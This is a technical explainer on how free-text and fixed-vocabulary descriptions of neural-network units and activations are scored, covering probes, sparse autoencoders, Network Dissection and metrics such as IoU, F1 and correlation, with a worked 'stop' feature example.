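# Scoring Free-Text Explanations of Neural Features Against Probes and Dictionaries

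## What is being scored, and against what

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of unlabeled numbers at each layer, and researchers attach descriptions to these numbers. Some descriptions are free text, an English phrase or paragraph usually written by another language model. Others come from a list of concepts chosen in advance. Either kind can be wrong, and a wrong description often reads as well as a right one, so researchers have developed procedures for scoring them. The meaning of a score depends on the claim in the description and on what the scorer compares it with.

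### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. An activation is the number or vector that some part of the network produces on a given input. A neuron is a single entry in one of the network's intermediate vectors, so it has one activation value per token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), the first survey of free-text descriptions for the parts of language models, counts a neuron as active when that value is positive.

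A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. This is called polysemanticity, and it makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their broad survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

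If a concept is spread over many neurons, it may be better to describe a direction than a neuron. An activation vector *h* with *n* entries is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A direction *d* in that space defines a weighted sum, *d*₁*h*₁ + *d*₂*h*₂ + …, which measures how strongly *h* points along *d*. A direction therefore has one activation value per input, as a neuron does, and the word "unit" covers both.

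Researchers use a probe to find the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept chosen in advance. They collect texts labelled for the concept (friendly and hostile reviews, for example), record the network's activations on them, and train a small classifier, usually linear, to predict the labels. The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the sums over the text.

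A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, *h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where almost all the coefficients *z* are zero. Each entry is a dictionary feature, and its coefficient is its activation on a given input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) enforced sparsity by setting all but the largest few coefficients to zero. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations.

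Training rewards close reconstruction from few entries and nothing else. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that entries no human could understand would satisfy the training objective equally well. Each entry is a numbered direction with a record of the texts where it was active, and a person or a model then has to read those texts and write down what they share.

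A feature may not have a simple description. Barez and colleagues describe a failure they call feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. An accurate description of that feature would have to mention the exception. The same survey reports that when researchers retrain a dictionary from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features reappear. So a description can be accurate about a feature that another training run would not have produced.

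### Two kinds of free text

The standard method for describing a unit goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They prompted GPT-4 with passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and had it describe what the neuron seemed to respond to. Typical results, in the examples Feldhus and Kopf give, are "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Each of these unit descriptions is a general claim about how one unit behaves across all inputs, including the many that the explainer never saw.

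*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two readings of the claim that a neuron represents a concept, such as the 1980s. On the observational reading, the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. The claim is false if the neuron is inactive on even one text about the 1980s, or active on even one text about something else. On the causal reading, the neuron mediates the concept inside the network, so changing the neuron changes how the network handles the concept. An intervention on the neuron that had no such effect would refute the claim on this reading.

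The inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output can suggest different descriptions. EleutherAI, an open research group that published a description pipeline in 2024, found a feature in the small model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but regularly made "her", "she" and "herself" more likely in the output. "Promotes gendered pronouns" is a good description of that feature, but a scorer that used only the activating texts would have no evidence for it. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation when it announced its GPT-2 work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, noting that the method explains a neuron as a function of the input text and leaves out its downstream effects.

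An activation description has a much narrower scope, covering one activation vector at one place in one input. The best-known examples come from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. The researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The resulting text suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit".

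That description would be false if this particular vector carried no such plan. Claude's behavior on other couplets is little evidence either way, whereas all the evidence for or against a unit description comes from other texts. The direct test is to change the vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and shifted the activation to match, the rhyme changed as predicted about half the time.

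Most activation descriptions contain several claims, which have to be checked in different ways. Some are about the passage the network has been reading, and anyone with the passage can check them. In one case, the description named a specific Korean chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the passage discussed Korean historical records without mentioning it. Other claims are about what the network is planning or suspects, which cannot be checked against the passage. In the rabbit example, the word "rabbit" had not yet appeared at the line break, so a checker who only compared the description with the text so far would have marked its most interesting claim as unsupported.

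The two kinds of description are easy to confuse, partly because similar methods can produce both. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a model that receives the direction of a dictionary feature, with no example texts, and writes an explanation of it. Like a natural language autoencoder, the model turns a vector into a sentence. But the vector is a dictionary entry rather than the activation at one point in a text, so the sentence is a claim about every input on which that entry is active. It has to be tested against the same evidence as a description written from examples.

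### The "stop" feature

A unit description can go wrong in opposite directions, as a small example shows. Leo Gao, working on the GPT-2 project, found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that the generated explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later described it as a feature active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and noted that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still got a high score. EleutherAI's version of the example, used here, replaces "can't" with "won't", so the feature is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't".

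Suppose three explainers describe the same feature as "the word stop", "stop after won't", and "stop after a negated verb". Four made-up sentences are enough to tell these descriptions apart.

| Text | Feature | "the word stop" | "stop after won't" | "stop after a negated verb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | active | picks it out | misses it | picks it out |
| The rain won't stop | active | picks it out | picks it out | picks it out |
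| I can't stop laughing | silent | picks it out | leaves it | picks it out |
| We met at the bus stop | silent | picks it out | leaves it | leaves it |

None of the three explanations describes all and only the texts that activate the feature. "The word stop" matches both active texts but also two silent ones. "Stop after won't" matches only active texts but misses half of them. "Stop after a negated verb" comes closest, and a careful reader would probably choose it. It sounds like a real linguistic category, but the feature doesn't follow that category, since "can't" is a negated verb too. Only the third sentence in the sample reveals this mistake.

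### Precision, recall, coverage and faithfulness

Precision is the share of the texts a description picks out on which the unit is active. Recall is the share of the activating texts that the description picks out. "The word stop" has full recall and poor precision, while "stop after won't" has full precision and poor recall. Gao and colleagues give a similar example from a real model, a GPT-2 feature whose explanation, a set of word patterns rather than a sentence, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Almost everything the patterns matched activated the feature, but they missed a little under half of the activating texts.

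The precision of an activation description is the share of its claims that are true. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a vector contains. Omission is still a fault, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists both incompleteness and factual error as remaining weaknesses of current methods.

Coverage is how much of what the network represents a method can express, so it is a property of the method rather than of a single description. (Feldhus and Kopf use the term differently, with "purity" and "coverage" meaning roughly what precision and recall mean above.) A probe for hostility may detect hostility almost without error, but it can't report anything else. A sparse autoencoder has millions of entries, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its gaps are hard to predict. Free text can in principle express anything that English can, though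 OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts for which people have no words. This range also allows a free-text method to make false claims about any subject, whereas a probe can be wrong only about its one question.

A description is faithful if what it says about the internal state is true, including any role it assigns to that state in producing the output. A description can have high precision and recall and still be unfaithful. Suppose someone describes the example feature as "stop after don't or won't, which the network uses to predict words of encouragement". The first half is exactly right, so the description would sort texts without error. But if switching the feature off left the predicted words unchanged, the second half would be false. A description can also be unfaithful in a subtler way, without making any causal claim. Šekrst and Geld repeat a warning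 from the original GPT-2 work that testing how well a label predicts activations cannot establish whether the label captures what the unit does or something correlated with it. The difference may appear only when the data change.

### Plausible to a reader, true of the network

A description is plausible when people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

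They also showed why usefulness is no substitute. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answer.

From this they concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in measuring faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation. Unit descriptions can be scored without that judgement, because the network provides a record of which texts activated the unit. A person or a model can use the description to predict which texts those were, and the predictions can be compared with the record. Most automated scoring is based on this idea, though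 it tests only the observational claim.

Activation descriptions have no such answer key. In *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that it does not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check an explanation's accuracy directly. Instead, it tests whether the activation can be rebuilt from the text. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation without describing it accurately, much as a nickname can pick out the right person while misdescribing him. The objection seems logically sound, but how often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

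Labels from a fixed vocabulary can mislead too. A one-word label on a probe can be as persuasive as a paragraph, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that users are prone to confirmation bias and may too readily assume that a probe has captured the concept it was trained on.

Since no one can inspect faithfulness directly, every test of it is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, adds that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their verdicts can vary between tasks and models. For unit descriptions, Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests into five families, which differ mainly in what they hold the description up against:

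- Predictive simulation has a second model predict the unit's activity from the description, and compares the predictions with the real activity.
- Input-based tests compare how the unit responds to texts that fit the description and to texts that do not.
- Output-based tests typically change the unit's activation and check whether the network's output shifts as the description implies.
- Semantic similarity measures how close the description comes in meaning to a reference label, where one exists.
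- Human evaluation asks people, who may be rating accuracy, clarity or usefulness.

The survey's main criticism is that most of the automated measures are still correlational. They can show that a description correlates with a unit's activity, but not what the unit does.

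## Readouts with a fixed vocabulary

A fixed vocabulary lets researchers define correct answers in advance. If the vocabulary includes "lamp" and people have outlined the lamps in a set of images, researchers can count how often a "lamp" readout is correct. They have built such readouts by matching neurons to labelled concepts, training probes, and using dictionary features as detectors.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

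Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to give neurons in image networks short labels automatically. They merged several image collections into one, Broden, where a single pixel can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. The neurons they studied produce a grid of activations for each image, one per location. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and find the activation value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
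2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark each pixel where the activation reaches that value.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

The cut-off looks very low, since an overlap of 8 pixels is enough when the marked region and the concept each cover 100 pixels. But the first step also keeps scores low, because it marks so few pixels. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a neuron whose marked pixels all lay inside it would still score only about 0.1. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) objects that labels found this way describe only a neuron's highest activations.

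Bau and colleagues paid raters to say whether each label described most of the image patches that strongly activated the neuron. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Neurons in early layers mostly respond to colors and textures, and Broden had too few labels of that kind.

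The researchers also tested whether the score distinguished learned neurons from arbitrary directions. They used a rotation to replace the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

### Combining labels into formulas

When a neuron responds to something outside the vocabulary, the procedure may return the nearest available label. Network Dissection labeled one neuron "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that another neuron, labeled "bullring", responded to sports fields in general.

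Their remedy was to search for logical formulas by joining promising labels to a further label with AND, OR or NOT, keeping the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeating. For the "bullring" neuron, the search produced a ten-term formula that includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, which raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. Across the 512 neurons of one layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some of that gain is automatic, because a higher length limit still allows every shorter formula, so the best score on the same images can't go down.

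A formula can be informative even when its concepts seem unrelated. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the neuron detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. They inspected 128 neurons by hand in this way and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

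The search is approximate, so it may miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes an exact search. The need for labelled regions is harder to avoid, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that this requirement mostly restricts the method to convolutional neurons. For a text network, Mu and Andreas used simpler concepts, such as whether a given word appears in a sentence.

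### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b* from an activation vector *h*, where *w* is the probe's direction and *b* is a constant, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the direction. For long texts, a probe also has to combine many tokens. The attention probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) learn one direction that sets how much weight each token gets and another that supplies the score.

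The researcher then tests the probe on labelled examples held out from training. The score is either accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for an alarm.

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing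 its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger probe could have memorized most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on real parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

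*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task gives it the same random tag every time, so the best strategy is memorization and the task hardly resembles real language. The criticism is fair, so this control detects only one kind of shortcut, memorization.

The right control depends on the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these in all 50 cases, by an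 average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Information the network does not use

Even a selective probe can accurately detect a property that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose the second of an activation's two entries is 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for all others. If the later layers multiply that entry by zero, changing it will have no effect on the output. A probe will still detect the past tense perfectly, because its training doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation.

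Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this situation on purpose in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so information about tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks detected tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the accuracy of a similar probe fell to about 61%, which is still above chance, so they had learned some information about tense that they did not need.

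A more direct test is to remove a property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT and found that a probe's performance on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that how well probes could decode the count did not always match how much the activations affected the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little information about the count.

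The direction of a probe is also a poor guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe into dictionary features. Removing features chosen partly by their activation flipped the model's behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most aligned with the probe. A probe's accuracy therefore supports only the claim that the information is present and easy to extract.

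### Dictionary features as detectors

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. A researcher can turn any feature into a detector by setting a threshold on its activation. It is harder to choose which of the many thousands of features to use. The researcher can trust the written labels or pick the features that best separate a set of labelled examples.

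In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) took the second approach on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. For each task, they selected the dictionary features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe.

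With many dictionaries to try, one will score best on some tasks by luck. To guard against this, the researchers selected the best method for each task on validation data, then measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with dictionary probes as candidates and once without. Under ordinary conditions, they selected a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than without dictionary probes.

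They expected dictionaries to help most when data were poor, since a probe that uses a short list of meaningful features should be less likely to overfit. To test this, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half the labels, and tested on texts that differed from the training texts. On average, dictionary probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

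Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset, with features pooled over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features in the same way, the share of tasks on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When they added attention probes, which also use all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

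### AxBench and the problem of labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also tested the written labels. They took 500 concepts from the automatically generated labels of a public set of dictionaries and used a language model to write 144 training examples for each. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that should not count. They measured how well each method detected the concept and how well it steered the model, meaning that it brought the concept into the model's answers without spoiling them. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

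| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The low score of 0.695 reflects the labels as much as the dictionaries. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best fitted the training examples, detection rose to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a good detector whose label described something else. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

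Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader would have no reason to doubt that description, but testing the feature on a labelled dataset revealed the error.

AxBench is less informative about activations than it appears. Counting words scored 0.914 on concept detection and a language model that read the text scored 0.929, so access to the network's activations added very little. The texts were synthetic, and statistical patterns in machine-written text may have made the concepts easy to spot. Good detection also did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of dictionary feature.

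Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated dictionaries. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts at the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered almost as well as fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but less well than prompting. Better labels were only part of the reason, since the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their original labels. The study did not retest detection, so the AxBench detection results stand.

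### Random dictionaries and known features

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that probes detect nameable concepts better than dictionaries do. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Linear probes reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best dictionary reached about 0.88. The probe figure covers only the 4,096 most frequent features, but the result suggests that the gap in real models is not just noise in the tests. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training objective on one small model and found no gain on a benchmark of 113 labelled tasks.

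By contrast, *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that probes on dictionary features detected laughter, emotion and accent almost as well as probes on raw activations. However, the raw-activation probes were close to perfect from the eighth layer on, so the tasks were probably too easy to show a difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt about these scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries in which some parts kept their random starting values, then looked for the single feature that best detected each concept. In one comparison, training changed only the rule for when each direction was active and left all the directions random. That dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one.

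This is probably because the dictionary is so large that some of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. In Bau and colleagues' experiment, randomly mixing the units eliminated most of the matching concepts, but there were only 256 units to search. A good detector found by searching a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature for the concept.

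### What a fixed list provides and what it leaves out

Fixed-vocabulary readouts take little compute. A linear probe needs only a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google has added probes to its production deployments of Gemini.

These readouts also come with a measured error rate, but that rate is only as accurate as the labels. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models recheck 1,000 examples from a well-known grammar dataset, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled examples, a single dictionary feature that was active on ungrammatical text did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels.

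The error rate also holds only for data similar to the data it was measured on. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, where it was not active on the phrase. Another feature separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a period.

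The main drawback is that the readout can't report a concept missing from the list. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe for one fixed policy, and its planned future work includes probes that users could redirect without training a new one for each policy.

A dictionary has a much longer list, but nobody chose its entries. Korznikov and colleagues tested which features dictionaries recover, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, yet every design reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. In a real model, where the true features are unknown, good reconstruction could hide the same gaps.

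Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that dictionaries are often worse at detecting known concepts, partly because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They argue that dictionaries are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to list, such as whatever makes some headlines attract more clicks than others. A probe can't do this because its concept is fixed in advance. But each newly found feature needs a free-text description, which then has to be scored.

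## Treating a description as a classifier

Researchers can score a free-text description as they would a fixed label once someone has sorted texts by whether the description fits them.

### Two vectors and a score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into a general framework called NeuronEval. The unit's activations on a set of inputs form one vector, *a*. A second vector, *c*, holds the probability that the described concept is present in each input, often 0 or 1. The score is a function of these two vectors, *s*(*a*, *c*). Evaluation methods from 19 earlier studies fit this form, although many of them look very different.

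In a typical crowd study, people look at inputs that strongly activated a unit and judge whether the description fits each one. Each entry of *c* is the share of raters who agreed, rounded to 0 or 1. The score is recall, the share of these inputs that fit the description. Raters don't need to see inputs that did not activate the unit, because recall does not depend on them. Network Dissection takes *c* from labelled pixels and computes the intersection over union. In simulation, *c* contains the predicted activations, and the score is their correlation with *a*.

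Written this way, the methods differ in the metric, the source of *c*, the size of the pieces they compare (pixels, tokens or whole inputs) and the dataset, each of which researchers can vary separately. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the test data should not overlap with the examples used to write the description, since a description may fit those examples and little else.

The unit can be a neuron, a dictionary feature or the output of a probe, and the description can be one word or a paragraph, so free text and fixed labels can be scored on the same scale. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the concept vectors, though. For a fixed label, *c* can come from an annotated dataset. For free text, a person or a model has to decide where the description applies, and their mistakes affect the score. The framework also leaves out claims about a unit's effect on the output, which Oikarinen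 and colleagues call perhaps its most significant limitation.

### The "stop" feature on 1,000 texts

Many metrics need yes-or-no values. Researchers usually count a unit as active on some top fraction of inputs, such as the top 5%, and count a concept as present where its entry in *c* is at least 0.5. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), which the description matches and which activate the unit
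- false positives (FP), which it matches but which leave the unit silent
- false negatives (FN), which activate the unit but which it misses
- true negatives (TN), which it does not match and which leave the unit silent.

Suppose the "stop" feature, which responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", is active on 20 of 1,000 texts. The description "the word stop" matches 100 texts, including all 20 active ones. "Stop after won't" matches 8 texts, all of them active. "Stop after a negated verb" matches 30, the 20 active texts and 10 others, such as texts containing "can't stop".

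| Measure | Formula | "the word stop" | "stop after won't" | "stop after a negated verb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP, FP, FN, TN | 20, 80, 0, 900 | 8, 0, 12, 980 | 20, 10, 0, 970 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
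| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order. Accuracy is nearly useless for a unit that is rarely active. A description that matched no texts would correctly classify the 980 texts where the unit is silent and score 0.98, higher than the description "the word stop".

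The correlation formula in the table is the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no values. For graded values, the calculation multiplies each input's deviation from the mean in *a* by its deviation from the mean in *c*, averages these products, and divides by the product of the two standard deviations. This graded version needs no cut-off for when a unit counts as active.

### Opposite rankings

Balanced accuracy ranks "the word stop" above "stop after won't", at 0.96 against 0.70, but correlation reverses the order, at 0.43 against 0.63. The measures differ in how they treat the 80 silent texts that "the word stop" wrongly matches. Balanced accuracy divides these mistakes by all 980 silent texts, which gives an error rate of about 8%, and averaging with recall halves the penalty to 4 points. Correlation penalizes them more because it also depends on precision, and 80 of the 100 texts the description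 matches are mistakes.

Correlation depends on both ratios. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that, when it is positive, it is the geometric mean of two quantities:

- Informedness is the share of active texts that the description matches plus the share of silent texts that it leaves out, minus 1. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.
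- Markedness is precision plus the share of unmatched texts on which the unit is silent, minus 1.

"The word stop" has an informedness of 0.92 but a markedness of only 0.20, so its correlation is √(0.92 × 0.20) ≈ 0.43. "Stop after won't" has values of 0.40 and 0.99, which give a correlation of 0.63. A description therefore needs to do well on both measures to get a high correlation. Ranking "stop after won't" higher seems better for describing a unit, because a reader who relied on "the word stop" would be wrong about four out of five texts it picked out.

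Correlation has a weakness too, because it depends on how common active texts are in the test set. Chicco and colleagues point out that this proportion is often arbitrary. Suppose a researcher keeps all 20 active texts but adds only 20 silent ones, drawn at random. "The word stop" now wrongly matches only one or two texts on average, so its precision and correlation both rise to about 0.92. The correlation for "stop after won't" falls to 0.50. The ranking flips even though the feature and both descriptions are unchanged. Balanced accuracy would hardly change, because it treats active and silent texts separately.

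### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity tests for metrics. Both deliberately damage a concept vector that fits a unit well.

The missing labels test randomly changes half of the 1s in *c* to 0s, which imitates a description that is too narrow. An explainer can produce such a description when a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts and the explainer names only one. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a description that is too broad. An explainer can make this mistake by naming something that all the strongest examples share with many inputs that don't activate the neuron. In both tests, a usable metric should score the damaged vector lower than the original.

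With a perfect description of the "stop" feature, the missing labels test would leave about 10 matches, all correct, so precision would stay at 1. The extra labels test would add about 20 wrong matches, but recall would stay at 1. IoU would fall to 0.5 in both tests.

The researchers ran the tests on real units in eight settings, using image models and versions of GPT-2. The units included hidden neurons, output neurons and linear probes, and the concept labels came from the datasets. For each metric, they measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and were active on between 1 in 10,000 and half of the inputs. A metric passed if, in every test, its score fell in more than 90% of cases on average across the settings.

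Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the means. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is plotted by varying the cut-off for counting a concept as present. The table gives averages for real units and includes some metrics that failed.

| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels |
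|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Mean activation difference compares a unit's average activation on inputs with and without the concept. Two other metrics gave inconclusive results, and rank correlation was among the remaining metrics that failed.

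Some settings differed from the averages. On the output neurons of a network trained to recognize places, removing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units. Only correlation and cosine similarity scored above 90% on both tests in all eight settings. The same metrics passed each test when the random changes were replaced with real narrower and broader categories, such as a class and its parent in a dictionary of word meanings.

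Most of the failures happen because units are rarely active. If a unit is active on a fraction γ of inputs and the description is perfect, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)). The drop is 0.01 for the "stop" feature, with γ = 0.02, and 0.0005 for a feature active on 1 input in 1,000, which is too small to notice. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases. The problem matters most for sparse autoencoders, because training makes their features rarely active.

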